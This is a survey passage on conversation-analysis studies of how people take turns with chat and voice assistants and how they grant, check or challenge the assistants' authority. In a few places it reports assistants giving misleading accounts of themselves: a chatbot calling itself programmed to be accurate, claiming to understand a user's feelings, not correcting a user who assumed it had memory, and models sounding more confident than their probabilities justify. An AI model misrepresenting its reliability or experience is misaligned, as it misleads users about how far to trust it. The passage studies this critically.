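Overlap disappears too. In *Text Overlap*, Kim, Chang and Bak (2025) compare this strict alternation to chess. They had seven pairs of people chat while each could see the other typing. The pairs interjected brief acknowledgements such as "yeah" and answered questions before they were finished. Kim and colleagues then trained a chatbot to do both, and 18 people tried it alongside a conventional one.

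Users took an average of 13 turns with the new chatbot, compared with 7.6 with the conventional one, and wrote messages that were nearly a third shorter. Part of the increase in turns came from longer conversations, since users' turns per minute rose by only half. The chatbots differed in training as well as interface, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of overlap, but it does show that strict alternation is a design choice and that typed chat can work without it. *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing* (2026) reports that the synthetic podcasts generated by Google's NotebookLM contain no overlapping turns, even though they imitate conversation.

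A pause also loses the meaning it has in talk. Suppose Ruth asks a colleague, "I can claim the whole laptop this year, can't I?" He says nothing for most of a second, so she adds, "Or do I have to spread it out?" He says yes, over three years. She took the delay as the start of a "no" and changed her question to one he could agree with, so he never had to contradict her.

If Ruth types the same question to an assistant, the reply may begin after four seconds whether or not the assistant agrees with her. The wait depends on how busy the servers are, how many working notes the model generates and whether it searches the web. A longer wait may mean that the question took more processing, but it isn't a sign of disagreement. The wording can still soften a disagreement, for example by opening with "Many people assume so, but". By then the disagreement is already on the screen, so Ruth can't pre-empt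 it.

The assistant also lacks this evidence about Ruth. If she frowns at the answer for two minutes and then types "OK", the model may receive the same text as if she had cheerfully typed it at once.

### Objecting to one claim in a long answer

An answer about ending a tenancy might run to twelve sentences and give the notice period as one month in the second. If a friend were explaining this aloud, the user could reply right after "one month" with "My contract says two." The friend would have to deal with that before going on, and the rest of the advice would be based on the right period.

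When a tenant asks about her notice period in typed chat, she will often see the whole answer at once, including the claim that the period is one month and a moving date based on that claim. To object, she has to go back and say which claim she means, and set aside whatever the answer ended on, which may be an offer to draft the letter to her landlord. If she types "Yes please", she accepts the offer without commenting on the notice period.

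This also weakens the next-turn proof procedure. When a listener hears one sentence and carries on without trouble, the analyst has some evidence that she found it acceptable for the purpose at hand. When a user replies "Yes please" to a twelve-sentence message that includes an offer, the analyst can see that she understood the offer but learns little about how she took the other eleven sentences.

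A user reading a typed answer can reread a sentence, compare it with a document such as a contract, and quote it back without losing her turn. Because these advantages may offset the effect of length, it is only plausible that a long answer makes her less likely to dispute one claim within it. A researcher could test this by placing the same error in short and long answers.

Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, analysed video of people using ChatGPT and found that they alternately treated it as a live partner in the exchange and as a static document. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, circulated by the research network Language Machines (2025), the interface splits interaction into separate messages and the participants build the timing around them. Two colleagues might, for instance, read an answer together, argue about it for five minutes, and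 then type a follow-up as though the assistant had just spoken. On this account, the assistant's part in the conversation depends on when people give it a turn, and much of what they do to arrange those turns never reaches the model.

### Voice agents that respond to any speech

A voice assistant has no send key, so its software has to detect when the user has finished. A common method is to detect speech, wait for a silence of a certain length and then generate a reply. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář examine what happens when people talk to or near such a device. Their videos, all in French, show 100 interactions between museum visitors and a Pepper robot in 2022, and 11 interactions with ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in Brittany in 2025, including a card game and someone reading the newspaper at home. OpenAI does not disclose how that mode detects the end of a turn, but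 its developer documentation suggests that it relies on silence.

Rudaz and colleagues analyse three episodes in which any audible speech might set off a reply, and people came to arrange their talk around that risk. They call this the *omnirelevance of speech*. In the museum episode, a visitor named Tom said goodbye to the robot three times because it kept responding to his farewells and reopening the conversation.

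Emma, who has lost her central vision, was using a voice agent for the first time and wanted it to read her a newspaper article. When it paused, she said "oui" or "d'accord", as listeners do to show that the speaker can go on. Five times, the assistant broke off in the middle of what it said next. Sometimes it responded to her acknowledgement ("Exactly!") before resuming. Only a whispered "oui" caused no trouble, presumably because the software did not detect it. After the fifth break, Emma twisted her mouth and made a clicking sound, as people do at their own slips. She made no more of these acknowledgements in the remaining several minutes of the recording.

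Listeners can use small words like "oui" to show, unit by unit, that they are following. A user who learns to withhold these words gives the assistant and the analyst less evidence of her understanding.

In the card game, a beginner called Cédric asked ChatGPT how many cards each player should get. His friend Guillaume held up three fingers and mouthed "three". The assistant answered ten. Adrien, another player, softly asked Guillaume "Ten cards?", and Guillaume shook his head and held up three fingers again. When Cédric told the assistant that his friend preferred three, it replied that three cards each was perfect to start with. Adrien smiled and laughed under his breath.

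Rudaz and colleagues call these exchanges *aside sequences*, which people design so that the device cannot pick them up. The players did not hide their gestures from the phone's camera, because only sound triggered a reply. Adrien was Rudaz himself, playing while he collected data, so one of the three players was not an ordinary user. The episode is still relevant to reliance because the players doubted the assistant's answer, compared it with what someone who knew the game had told them, and rejected it, mostly by means the assistant could not detect. A log of its conversation with Cédric would show a preference for three cards but not the dispute.

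Rudaz and colleagues acknowledge that single excerpts support only limited generalisation. They also warn against comparing the museum and the card game too closely, because the museum visitors had come to try out the robot, while the card players were occupied with their game.

### Faster voice models and full duplex

A *full-duplex* model processes incoming speech while producing its own. It can therefore respond without waiting for a fixed silence, and in principle it can keep talking through a listener's "mm hm". In 2024 Kyutai, a laboratory in Paris, reported that its full-duplex model Moshi had a delay of about 200 milliseconds, close to the average gap between turns in human conversation. *Everything Counts* reports that models that continuously predict when a turn will end allow smoother exchanges, but that such models and full-duplex systems were almost absent from commercial products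 when it was written.

A system that handles speech directly is not necessarily full-duplex. OpenAI's gpt-realtime takes in and produces speech without a separate transcription step, but in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues ran it with a detector that treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn. With that setting, a learner who pauses for half a second to find a word may lose her turn.

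A system that always answered after 200 milliseconds would match the average human gap between turns, but its timing would still give Ruth no warning. OpenAI cited the ten-language study when it launched GPT-4o in 2024. Federico Rossano, who co-wrote the study, objected that the company had treated the average as a target, even though delays and overlaps mean something to the people talking.

### What learners do with the time

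Scheinberg and colleagues had 78 university learners of German look for differences between pictures, once with a classmate and once with gpt-realtime. The learners took 67 turns on average with a classmate and 22 with the AI. Their turns were longer with the AI, at 18 words compared with 12, but they spoke for 37 per cent of the session, compared with 48 per cent with a classmate. The model took up more of the time than a classmate did, even though the researchers had told it to keep to one or two sentences.

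Learners also waited longer to speak after the AI's turns (0.61 seconds) than after a classmate's (0.32 seconds). Some of this may come from the set-up. Classmates worked face to face or on Zoom, while the AI sessions used audio only, and the interface may have added delays.

*Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (Waring, 2026) uses single cases to compare 30 recordings of language learners talking with ChatGPT and 30 of learners talking with proficient English speakers. All the conversations start from the same scenario, in which classmates meet on a Monday. One learner said she had relaxed at home with her husband and would do the same next weekend. After 1.8 seconds of silence, ChatGPT replied that this sounded "really cozy". Waring notes that between people, such a silence would suggest something less welcome was coming.

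Other long silences did come before trouble. A learner asked ChatGPT which of several things it liked most, and after 2.8 seconds it offered to help if she ever wanted more ideas. Another said she had seen *Moby Dick* at the opera, and three seconds later the assistant remarked that *La Bohème* was a classic. Long silences came before both praise and failures, so these learners could not have used them to tell whether the system had picked up what they said.

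The software can also misinterpret silence. One learner said "I like that's" and paused for three seconds. ChatGPT replied "that sounds great" before he had said what he liked. A human partner might have waited or suggested a word.

Waring also finds benefits in talking with ChatGPT. Learners could take long turns, choose topics and ask questions, which they rarely get to do in a classroom. They could do the same with the proficient speakers, but many learners have no such partner to practise with.

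### From timing to trust

We can only infer how all this affects trust. Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, argues that the fluid output, trained overconfidence and interactive design of language models exploit the ways people make sense of one another. That inference is reasonable, given how much people read into a human delay, but someone could just as easily argue that odd silences and interruptions keep reminding users that they are dealing with a machine.

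The closest measurements concern whether people like the exchange. *Everything Counts* describes an experiment in which people found a robot more cooperative when it took account of their gaze as well as their speech. Scheinberg and colleagues surveyed 55 learners before and after the task. Learners who paused more within their own turns were less satisfied with the AI, but their share of the talking time made no detectable difference. Satisfaction is a poor measure of trust, because a learner can enjoy talking to an assistant without believing what it tells her. Neither study tested whether timing made people more likely to act on a wrong answer.

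A direct test would be to give people the same wrong answer after different delays, with and without a hesitant opening, and count how many check it. This test will become more useful as voice models improve. A model trained on recorded conversation could learn to pause and say "well" before disagreeing, as people do, and Ruth would again have a warning that a "no" was coming. She still wouldn't know whether the "no" was right, and a wrong "yes" might still come without any delay.

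## How questions and answers give the assistant authority

People who ask a question usually present themselves as knowing less than whoever they ask. A user who asks a chat assistant how to get rid of damp therefore treats it as more knowledgeable before it answers. Conversation analysts use the term *epistemics* for how people claim, grant and dispute knowledge in conversation.

### Status and stance

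In *Epistemics in action* (2012), the sociologist John Heritage distinguished between the epistemic status and the epistemic stance involved in a question. *Epistemic status* is what the parties take each other to know about a matter. *Epistemic stance* is how a turn presents its speaker, as knowing more or less than the other party. Status tends to last, since a patient continues to know more about her own marriage than her doctor does, while stance can change from one sentence to the next. In Heritage's example, "Are you married?" and "You're married" concern the same fact, but the first presents the speaker as not knowing it and the second as already knowing it. He writes K+ for the party who knows more and K− for the party who knows less.

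Status and stance usually match. Heritage (2013) argues in *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds* that when they don't, status can override grammar. Jack Sidnell, another conversation analyst, imagines a woman who has just woken up and says "It's raining" on the phone to a friend in the park. The friend will probably hear a question, but if the friend says the same words, the woman will hear news. In *The inference making machine meets the epistemic engine*, Lynch traces the idea to the linguist William Labov's 1972 rule that a statement about something only the listener knows, such as "You were up late last night", counts as a request for confirmation.

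Heritage (2012) argues in *The epistemic engine* that differences in knowledge drive sequences of talk. Indicating that one party knows something the other doesn't is enough to start a sequence and justify it. The sequence closes when the parties acknowledge that their knowledge is now equal, at least for practical purposes. In one call that Heritage analyses, Ida rang Jenny to say that some things had arrived from a shop. Jenny said "Oh" and asked if she could come round. On this account, the "Oh" acknowledged that Jenny now knew what Ida knew, so they could move on to the visit.

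The account does not require the information to be true. If Ida had misread the label on the parcel, Jenny's "Oh" would still have closed the sequence.

### One question worded three ways

Suppose Marta has had her kitchen plastered and wants to paint it. She could type any of these to an assistant:

- "How long does new plaster need before I can paint it?"
- "Is four weeks long enough for new plaster to dry before I paint it?"
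- "So I can paint new plaster after four weeks."

With the open question, Marta claims to know only that there is a waiting time. She asks for a figure without offering one of her own that the answer could contradict. If the assistant answers "two weeks" and she thanks it, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether she had expected two weeks or two months.

When a user asks whether four weeks is long enough, she shows that she has a figure but isn't sure of it. The question invites a yes or a no. A bare "yes" would do, but a "no" would normally come with a better figure and perhaps a reason.

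With the statement, Marta presents herself as almost certain, and the assistant only has to confirm. To disagree, it would have to contradict her. The statement also depends most on status to be heard as a question. Marta's plasterer would hear it as a request for confirmation because they both take him to know about plaster, whereas her young son would hear it as information.

Heritage and Raymond (2021), in *Preference and Polarity*, argue that the positive or negative wording of a yes/no question also conveys how likely the speaker thinks something is. "Do I need any primer?" suggests that the speaker expects a no, and "I'll need primer, won't I?" suggests that they expect a yes.

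The open question therefore gives the assistant the most authority, because the assistant alone supplies the figure. In the other two versions, Marta supplies it and a "yes" adds only agreement. This difference matters when studying errors, because a wrong "two weeks" and a wrong "yes" may have different causes.

### What users ask

*A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, uses 58 conversations that Okada collected from 45 people between October 2023 and March 2024. The participants were adults in the United States who already used chatbots but did not work or study in artificial intelligence or computer science. Okada built a web page that connected them to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Participants could talk about anything for as long as they liked, and then choose whether to submit the transcript.

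Okada identified nine strategies users had for finding out what the system could do or getting more out of it. Users tried at least one in 42 of the 58 conversations.

| Strategy | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what the system is or can do | 15 | Where does it get its information? |
| Giving feedback | 15 | Telling it that its suggestions are unhelpful |
| Rephrasing a request | 14 | Asking again for a shorter, less formal email |
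| Assuming a shared time or place | 14 | What is the traffic like right now? |
| Asking if it can help before asking for help | 13 | Does it know anything about knitting? |
| Treating it as having feelings or tastes | 9 | What is its favourite animal? |
| Quizzing it | 8 | What is "hello" in Spanish? |
| Disputing its choice of words | 5 | Why "coriander leaves" and not "cilantro"? |
| Testing its record of the conversation | 3 | Asking it to list numbers entered earlier |

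Users who asked what the system was were trying to establish its status, but they could ask only the system itself. One user asked what it was and then whether it was safe. The system said it was safe and described itself as "programmed to provide helpful and accurate responses". Okada calls this description misleading for a product trained on a large body of text. The answer is also circular, because anyone unsure whether to believe the system's answers has to decide whether to believe this one.

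Quizzing shows how much the knowledge users display, their stance, can differ from the knowledge they have. One user asked about the gap between scientists and practitioners in occupational psychology, got an explanation and typed "that's pretty good". The user had asked as if they didn't know the answer, then assessed it like someone who could judge it. Okada counted a question as a quiz only if the user assessed the answer in the next turn or the question was trivial, such as one-digit arithmetic. If this user had left without replying to the explanation, the exchange would have looked like an ordinary request for information.

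Okada notes that a questioner also has a kind of power, because a question puts pressure on the other party to respond and limits what counts as a response. Heritage (2026), in *Epistemic Authority*, separates authority over the facts from *deontic* authority, the right to decide what will be done. A user who types "Make it shorter" exercises deontic authority, and she can direct the whole exchange this way while still accepting all of the assistant's factual claims.

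Okada infers from the transcripts that some users mistakenly believed the system had live information, knew where they were or would improve because of their feedback. One user greeted it with "hello again" and mentioned "still working" on a cover letter, as though it remembered an earlier session, and the system did not correct them. Okada acknowledges that inferring beliefs from wording is uncertain, because someone who asks about traffic may be testing the system. Some of these beliefs would be correct about current products with web search and memory.

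In a survey before the chat, Okada asked participants how often the outputs of such systems were true, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). The mean was 4.42, and nobody chose "always". To protect privacy, Okada kept the 57 survey responses separate from the transcripts, so nobody can tell whether participants who gave lower ratings worded their questions differently.

Okada also compared the conversations with a random sample of 58 from Chatbot Arena, a website where hobbyists and researchers rank the answers of two models. Only 12 of the 58 contained any of the nine strategies. Okada thinks expert users need them less, which may be true, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. The Arena conversations averaged 2.38 turns, compared with 10.37 in the main collection (leaving out one very long conversation), so they had much less room for such strategies. Arena visitors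 also came to compare models, and Okada had drawn up the categories from the main collection.

In *Indexing stance in 'initiating actions' in human-AI interaction*, Alvanoudi examines how Greek users word their opening requests to ChatGPT 5.2 for information and for action. Alvanoudi asks whether users treat the assistant as an authority on the facts, or as a benefactor unlikely to face obstacles to helping. Follow-up interviews are meant to explore how aware users are of these practices. The abstract describes the study as exploratory and gives no results or number of participants. Its claim that such exchanges position the assistant as more knowledgeable than the user comes from earlier work and is not a finding about Greek users.

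The authority a user grants a chatbot may also change over time. Gubina, in *The Longitudinal Emergence of Social Relations in Learner-AI Interaction*, followed one learner of German who talked with chatbots regularly for six months. At first the learner often apologised for her mistakes and thanked the chatbot for each word it supplied. Later she apologised mostly for technical problems and thanked it for the conversation as a whole. Gubina concludes that the learner had come to treat the chatbot less as an authority assessing her and more as a partner. The study covers only one learner, and a warmer relationship does not necessarily make users more sceptical of a chatbot's answers about grammar.

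### How assistants word their claims

According to Heritage, people with authority tend to assert things with few qualifications, while people with less authority soften what they assert. In one of his examples, a neighbour says to a grandmother, "They're a lovely family now, aren't they", and the "aren't they" defers to the grandmother because it is her family. Authority may come from personal experience, skill in a field or membership of a profession that controls who may enter it. An assistant asked about plastering has never plastered a wall and belongs to no profession. It may well give the right answer, because it was trained on a great deal of text by people who know about plaster, but confident wording alone does not show that the answer is right.

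Suppose Marta's plasterer tells her, "New plaster needs two weeks." She can ask how he knows. If the paint peels, she can blame him, refuse to pay or warn her neighbours.

"It usually takes about two weeks" commits him to less. He still needs a reason for the figure, and she can ask what would make her wall an exception. "Studies show that two weeks is enough" means that such studies exist and that he knows something about them, so if he can't name one, she may decide that he was bluffing. "I've checked, and two weeks is enough" reports something he did, so if he didn't check, he lied, even if two weeks turns out to be right.

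An assistant can produce all four sentences, and Marta can respond to each with the same questions. The assistant will usually generate an answer, but it has no fee or reputation to lose if the answer is wrong. Okada makes this point about criticism, which assigns responsibility to a listener even though a language model cannot take any. The company that runs the product may have to answer in court, but it does not take part in the conversation.

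The four wordings differ in how easily Marta can test them. She can compare the plain assertion with the instructions on the paint tin. If the assistant cites studies, she can ask for them and look them up. The claim to have checked is true only if the product did something, such as run a web search, and she can often see whether it did because many products display their searches and attach links. The hedge is the hardest to test because "usually about two weeks" is compatible with almost any result on her wall. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the hedge makes her more careful.

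Okada's transcripts contain cases of plain assertion and hedging. One user asked for critiques of evidence-based practice and then typed "source?" The system replied that it had no direct access to external sources, and the user pointed out that Bing Chat provided them. A person who listed claims and then could not give a source for any of them would have lost credibility, but this user compared the system with another product.

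Another user thought that "titter" sounded nervous, although a dictionary suggested otherwise. The system answered that the word could describe either a nervous laugh or a light, restrained one, and that the user's perception was valid. The system deferred to the user on how the word sounded to them, which the user knew best. But a person could use the same wording to avoid saying whether the dictionary was right.

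When a user described their mental health, the system also replied, "I understand that feeling." A person who says this claims authority from having been through something similar, and the listener could ask when that was, but the language model had no such experience to describe.

In *Signaling Confidence*, Katzir and Levshina study such wording on a larger scale. They build on earlier findings that language models word their claims more confidently than their internal probabilities justify. They compare 12,000 human texts with continuations written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, using more than 30 features that mark stance, such as adverbs of certainty. In their preliminary results, these features helped a statistical classifier tell the sources apart, and models tuned to follow instructions resembled the human writers less than untuned models did. These results do not yet establish that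 the models sound more certain than the human writers. The texts also came from genres such as news and fiction, which may differ from answers to a user's question.

Spiess, in *Interactional relevance at the heart of participancy*, trained a GPT model on schoolchildren's arguments and compared 27,707 of its utterances with what the children had said at the same points. The generated utterances systematically failed to build what he calls epistemic identities. A child might build one, for instance, by claiming to know about dogs and then continuing to speak as the one who knows about them. The model imitated children in an argument, so the result may not hold for commercial assistants, which companies train to keep a consistent manner.

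### Lynch's objection and Heritage's reply

Some researchers reject the idea of epistemic status. Lynch and Wong (2016), in *Reverting to a hidden interactional order*, connect it with theories from linguistics and cognitive science that treat conversation as a transfer of information. Conversation analysts are supposed to rely on what the parties visibly do. The critics object that an analyst who assigns epistemic status to a speaker is assuming a state of knowledge that the transcript may not show.

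In *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions*, Lindwall, Lymer and Ivarsson (2016) test the idea on Heritage's own examples. In one, a doctor asked a patient "Are you married?", the patient said no, and the doctor said "You're divorced currently", which the patient confirmed. For Heritage, the statement worked as a question because the patient was the authority on her own marriage. Lindwall and colleagues point out that the doctor was going through a medical history item by item, so the patient had every reason to hear the next item as another question. On their reading, the statement's place in the sequence explains everything that epistemic status was supposed to explain.

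Lynch tried to assign status line by line in a call to a suicide prevention centre that Harvey Sacks had discussed in a 1964 lecture. The caller said that during a quarrel his wife had stepped between him and their child, he had gone to move her out of the way, and her sister had called the police. The call-taker asked, "Didn't you smack her one?" The caller said no. The call-taker told him he was leaving something out and suggested that he had shoved her, and the caller agreed that he had.

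The caller had been there, so he should have had the higher status. Yet a stranger who knew only what the caller had told him corrected the story, reasoning that people do not call the police for nothing. Lynch could confidently assign status only in the opening line. He had the same difficulty with police interviews, where an investigator who claims to know from other witnesses what happened may be bluffing.

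Heritage (2018), in *The ubiquity of epistemics*, rejects the charges that he replaces accountability with psychology, flouts the next-turn proof procedure and relies on a hidden order. His definition of status supports him against the first and last charges, because it concerns what the parties jointly recognise about who knows what. For example, a grandmother's authority to speak about her own family is public when neighbours defer to her. In *The Epistemics of Epistemics* (Heritage, 2024), he accepts that analysts may attribute knowledge to people only if the recorded interaction supports it, and sets out seven sources of evidence for such attributions. People present themselves as knowing more or less, and others uphold or contest how they present themselves.

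This answers well the charge that status has to be a hidden state of mind. It is less convincing for the disputed examples, where Heritage has to show that the parties relied on status and not just on what had happened earlier in the conversation. The doctor's statement fits both explanations. Analysts can accept the idea of stance without settling this dispute, and treat status as something they have to demonstrate in each case.

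### When the assistant's knowledge is in doubt

The dispute affects how analysts study chat assistants. If they mark the assistant as K+ because it answers questions, they assume that it knows the answers, but a study of over-reliance needs to find out whether those answers are right. Marking it as K− because language models make mistakes would overlook the authority that users give it. Heritage's definition doesn't settle the choice, because it requires both parties to recognise who knows more, and it is disputed whether a language model recognises such things.

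The transcript can show how the assistant words its answer and how the user treats it. If Marta reads "two weeks" and types "Great, I'll book the decorator", she treats the assistant as knowing about plaster. On Heritage's account, the imbalance in knowledge that her question opened is now closed, even if two weeks is wrong.

In Lynch's police interviews, the suspect also hears a confident claim and can't tell from its wording what evidence, if any, supports it. But the investigator knows whether he has spoken to any witnesses. If Marta asks the assistant how sure it is, its reply may be no better informed than its first answer.

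Marta can still contest the assistant's authority with knowledge of her own. If she types "But one corner is still dark", she counters a general rule with something she has seen, and Heritage counts direct experience as a primary source of authority. Patients do much the same when they tell a doctor that a drug makes them dizzy. The assistant may know more than Marta about how plaster dries, but it has no information about that corner unless she describes her wall or sends a photograph.

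## What users do after an answer: accept, check or challenge

Suppose Owen asks a chat assistant how often to water a potted lemon tree in winter. It answers "once a week", and he types "Should I bring it indoors?" His question can be read as accepting the answer, even though he hasn't thanked the assistant or said he agrees, because someone who thought once a week was far too much would probably have said so before moving on.

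A user can first show what she makes of an answer in the turn that follows it. She can *accept* it by proceeding with it, *check* it by asking for its basis or for confirmation ("Are you sure?"), or *challenge* it by disputing it ("That would drown it").

### Why acceptance usually means going on

In 1989 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer argued that a statement becomes common ground between two people only when there is enough evidence that both have understood and accepted it. They counted a relevant next contribution as one kind of evidence, so nobody has to say "I accept that". When Owen asks about bringing the tree indoors, he requests something new and leaves the last answer unchallenged.

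Checking or challenging an answer takes more work than accepting it. If Owen types "Are you sure?", he has to wait for a reply and read it before he asks his next question. Progressivity, the preference for keeping a conversation moving, therefore favours letting the answer stand. So does the preference for agreement; agreeing takes less explaining than disagreeing.

The preference for agreement may weaken with a machine, since Owen has no reason to fear offending it. Progressivity doesn't depend on politeness in the same way, because he wants to get on to his next question whether a person or a machine is answering.

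### Settling for a wrong answer

*Pepper, what do you mean?* (Stommel, de Rijk and Boumans, 2022) analyses 36 video recordings of the robot-led health survey mentioned earlier, in which some people let an error stand even though they knew the right answer. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis, reports miscommunication in every interview, with more than 300 instances in total. Usually the robot misheard or did not respond. Participants repeated an answer 239 times, speaking more loudly and with small pauses, and rephrased an answer 51 times.

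One participant answered "a ten" on a scale from naught to ten, and the robot did not respond. The participant tried "ten", which the robot took as "naught". When the robot asked again, the participant said "nine". Another participant said "with some effort", which the robot twice registered as "without any effort". The participant then used the "skip" command. Stommel and colleagues call replies like "nine" *second best answers*, and suggest that participants gave them to avoid more repair and get on with the survey.

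The participant had already said "ten" twice, so ignorance cannot explain the "nine". This is clearer evidence of progressivity than most chat transcripts can offer. But here the robot asked the questions, and a point on a survey scale probably mattered little to the participant. Someone asking about a drug dose has more reason to stop and check the answer. The participants were also persistent, repeating or rephrasing themselves about eight times per interview.

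Some people also blame themselves when a machine fails. In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, a study in a hospital geriatric unit, one participant asked whether they were speaking loudly enough, and another wondered whether a mask was the problem. Participants made such comments both before and after the researchers added a language model to the robot. Users who think they caused the problem have less reason to challenge the machine.

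### Counting replies to chat assistants

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted how often users of chat assistants accept, check or challenge what they read. They used English conversations from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users shared publicly, and Biswas and Lin used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from April 2023 to October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to data collection, and Biswas and Lin used those in the United States up to July 2025.

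Pairing each answer with the user's next message gave 489,283 labelled pairs from 98,007 conversations. Of these, 368,644 qualified, meaning the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it.

Biswas and Lin illustrate their coding rules with an assistant that says applications close on Friday, citing an agency's official notice. The reply "Where does it say that?" counts as checking. The reply "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging, whether or not the user is right. Continuing without a visible check or challenge counts as accepting. A message that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging. A question about how to carry out a step can count as accepting, because it builds on the answer. A bare "ok" may be too ambiguous to count.

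Biswas and Lin use *scrutiny* to mean checking or challenging an answer. Users did this for 28.7 per cent of the qualifying answers overall, 30.3 per cent in ShareChat and 25.2 per cent in WildChat. After the rest, they went on without doing either.

The count covers only answers that received a reply, so it leaves out users who read an answer and closed the window, who may have accepted it completely. The share of all checkable answers that met with visible doubt must therefore be lower than 28.7 per cent.

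After accepting one answer, users challenged the next 10.1 per cent of the time and checked it 8.2 per cent. This is a little surprising, because checking is milder and gives the other party a chance to back down. Users may feel less need to be tactful with a machine than with a person. The coding rules could also explain the result, since they count any reply that proposes a specific alternative as a challenge, even a polite one.

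### Sources, hedges and the user's task

In 31.9 per cent of qualifying answers, the assistant appealed to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a written web address. Biswas and Lin detected the appeals by matching phrases, and a small audit suggested that only two thirds of the matches were correct. Allowing for this lowers the ratio of appeals to web addresses from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

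Users may have seen more links than the records preserve. Perplexity, a search product, displays sources with its answers, yet only 0.5 per cent of its recorded answers contain a written web address. Some of its sources are saved in a separate field, but 39.8 per cent of its answers with citation-like wording have no preserved source. An analyst may therefore think that a user accepted "research shows" without any sources when the answer she saw included three links.

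Biswas and Lin also examined whether certain features of an answer are associated with checking or challenging. They report *relative risk ratios*, which compare how often users do one thing rather than another, with and without a given feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For hedged answers, the ratio for checking against accepting is 1.10, with topic, answer length, model and other measured factors held constant. If ten users check for every hundred who accept after answers without a hedge, then eleven check for every hundred who accept after hedged answers.

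| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Hedging was the only feature for which Biswas and Lin found a statistically significant difference between the two columns, and that difference was just 6 per cent. Even if the hedges caused the extra checking, the effect would be small, at one more check for every hundred acceptances. The hedges may not have caused it, because a hard question can lead the assistant to hedge and also make the user doubt the answer.

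Users more often checked or challenged answers that included a written link, with ratios of 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging after adjusting for the platform. That seems odd if links reassure people. Sceptical users may have asked for the links, or a link may give users something to find fault with, but these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The associations also varied by task. In technical help, hedged answers were associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86), perhaps because a user who reads "it may be the cable" has an obvious follow-up question and little to dispute. In information seeking, refusals were associated much more strongly with challenging (2.93) than with checking (1.83). Displayed reasoning text was associated more with challenging in ShareChat but more with checking in WildChat, so an overall average can hide opposite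 patterns.

None of this predicts an individual reply very well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features of the answer scored 0.551. Predictions from the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592, and predictions from everything Biswas and Lin measured scored 0.621. Users' objections probably depend a lot on what they already know and what they plan to do with the answer, neither of which Biswas and Lin measured.

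### Doubt gathers in some conversations

Users varied widely in how often they scrutinised answers. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users checked or challenged at least 70 per cent of the answers they engaged with. This tenth included 14.0 per cent of conversations about technical help and 12.4 per cent of those seeking information, but only 5.2 per cent of those about writing.

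Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so again at the next one. This mostly reflects differences between conversations, rather than one doubt leading to another. If an analyst pools turns from a conversation in which the user questions nearly every answer and one in which the user questions none, one question will usually follow another, even if no question led to the next.

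When Biswas and Lin made comparisons only within each conversation, the association ranged from about minus 3 to plus 8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. They also shuffled the replies within each conversation. A challenge was 24.6 points more likely after a challenge than after an acceptance in the original order, and 18.3 points more likely in the shuffled order. For checking, the differences were 13.6 and 10.8 points.

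Many conversations contain little doubt and some contain a great deal, so it would be misleading to describe the typical user as questioning a little over a quarter of what she reads. These differences between conversations are not necessarily differences between people, because someone who accepts every suggestion about a cover letter may dispute every line of a tax calculation. A conversation may also contain many challenges because the assistant made repeated mistakes.

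### How far to trust the labels

The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B assigned all the labels. One person reviewed 650 of them without seeing the model's decisions, and agreed with 92 per cent of the "challenging" labels, 89 per cent of the "checking" labels and 81 per cent of the "accepting" labels. These figures measure *precision*, the share of assigned labels that were correct. *Recall*, the share of all real challenges that the model found, is unknown. Biswas and Lin also did not measure whether two people applying the rules would agree.

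The figure for accepting matters most because it is the lowest and applies to the largest category. Biswas and Lin do not report what the wrongly labelled acceptances were. If they were all checks or challenges, the scrutiny rate would be about 42 per cent. If they were all replies that should have been excluded, it would be about 33 per cent. Both estimates ignore errors in the other labels, but they show that the scrutiny rate of 28.7 per cent is only approximate.

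Even a correct "accepting" label means only that the user expressed no doubt in the conversation. The user may have checked the answer in another tab, or disbelieved it and moved on. Accepting an answer is also different from over-relying on it, since the answer may have been right.

### Going along with an assistant's proposals

Assistants also propose their own next steps, such as keeping a letter formal. A user can accept these proposals without comment, just as she can accept a fact. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied what happens after such proposals in 1,796 WildChat conversations with at least three user messages each. They found 395 proposals, counting only the assistant's choices about how it will proceed and not advice for the user to carry out.

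The examples in this table are invented replies to a proposal to write a formal letter to a landlord.

| Response | Example | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit acceptance | "Mention the broken boiler." | 41.3% |
| No uptake | "What's the capital of Peru?" | 24.3% |
| Revision | "Make it friendlier." | 21.5% |
| Explicit acceptance | "Yes, formal is good." | 7.3% |
| Rejection | "No, don't write to him." | 3.5% |
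| Acceptance with limits | "Yes, but only for this letter." | 2.0% |

Implicit acceptance was more than five times as common as explicit acceptance. Revision was about six times as common as rejection. This fits both preference and progressivity, because a user who asks for a friendlier letter, for example, turns down part of the proposal but still moves the task forward. Language models identified and verified the proposals, so these rates have some of the same uncertainty as Biswas and Lin's.

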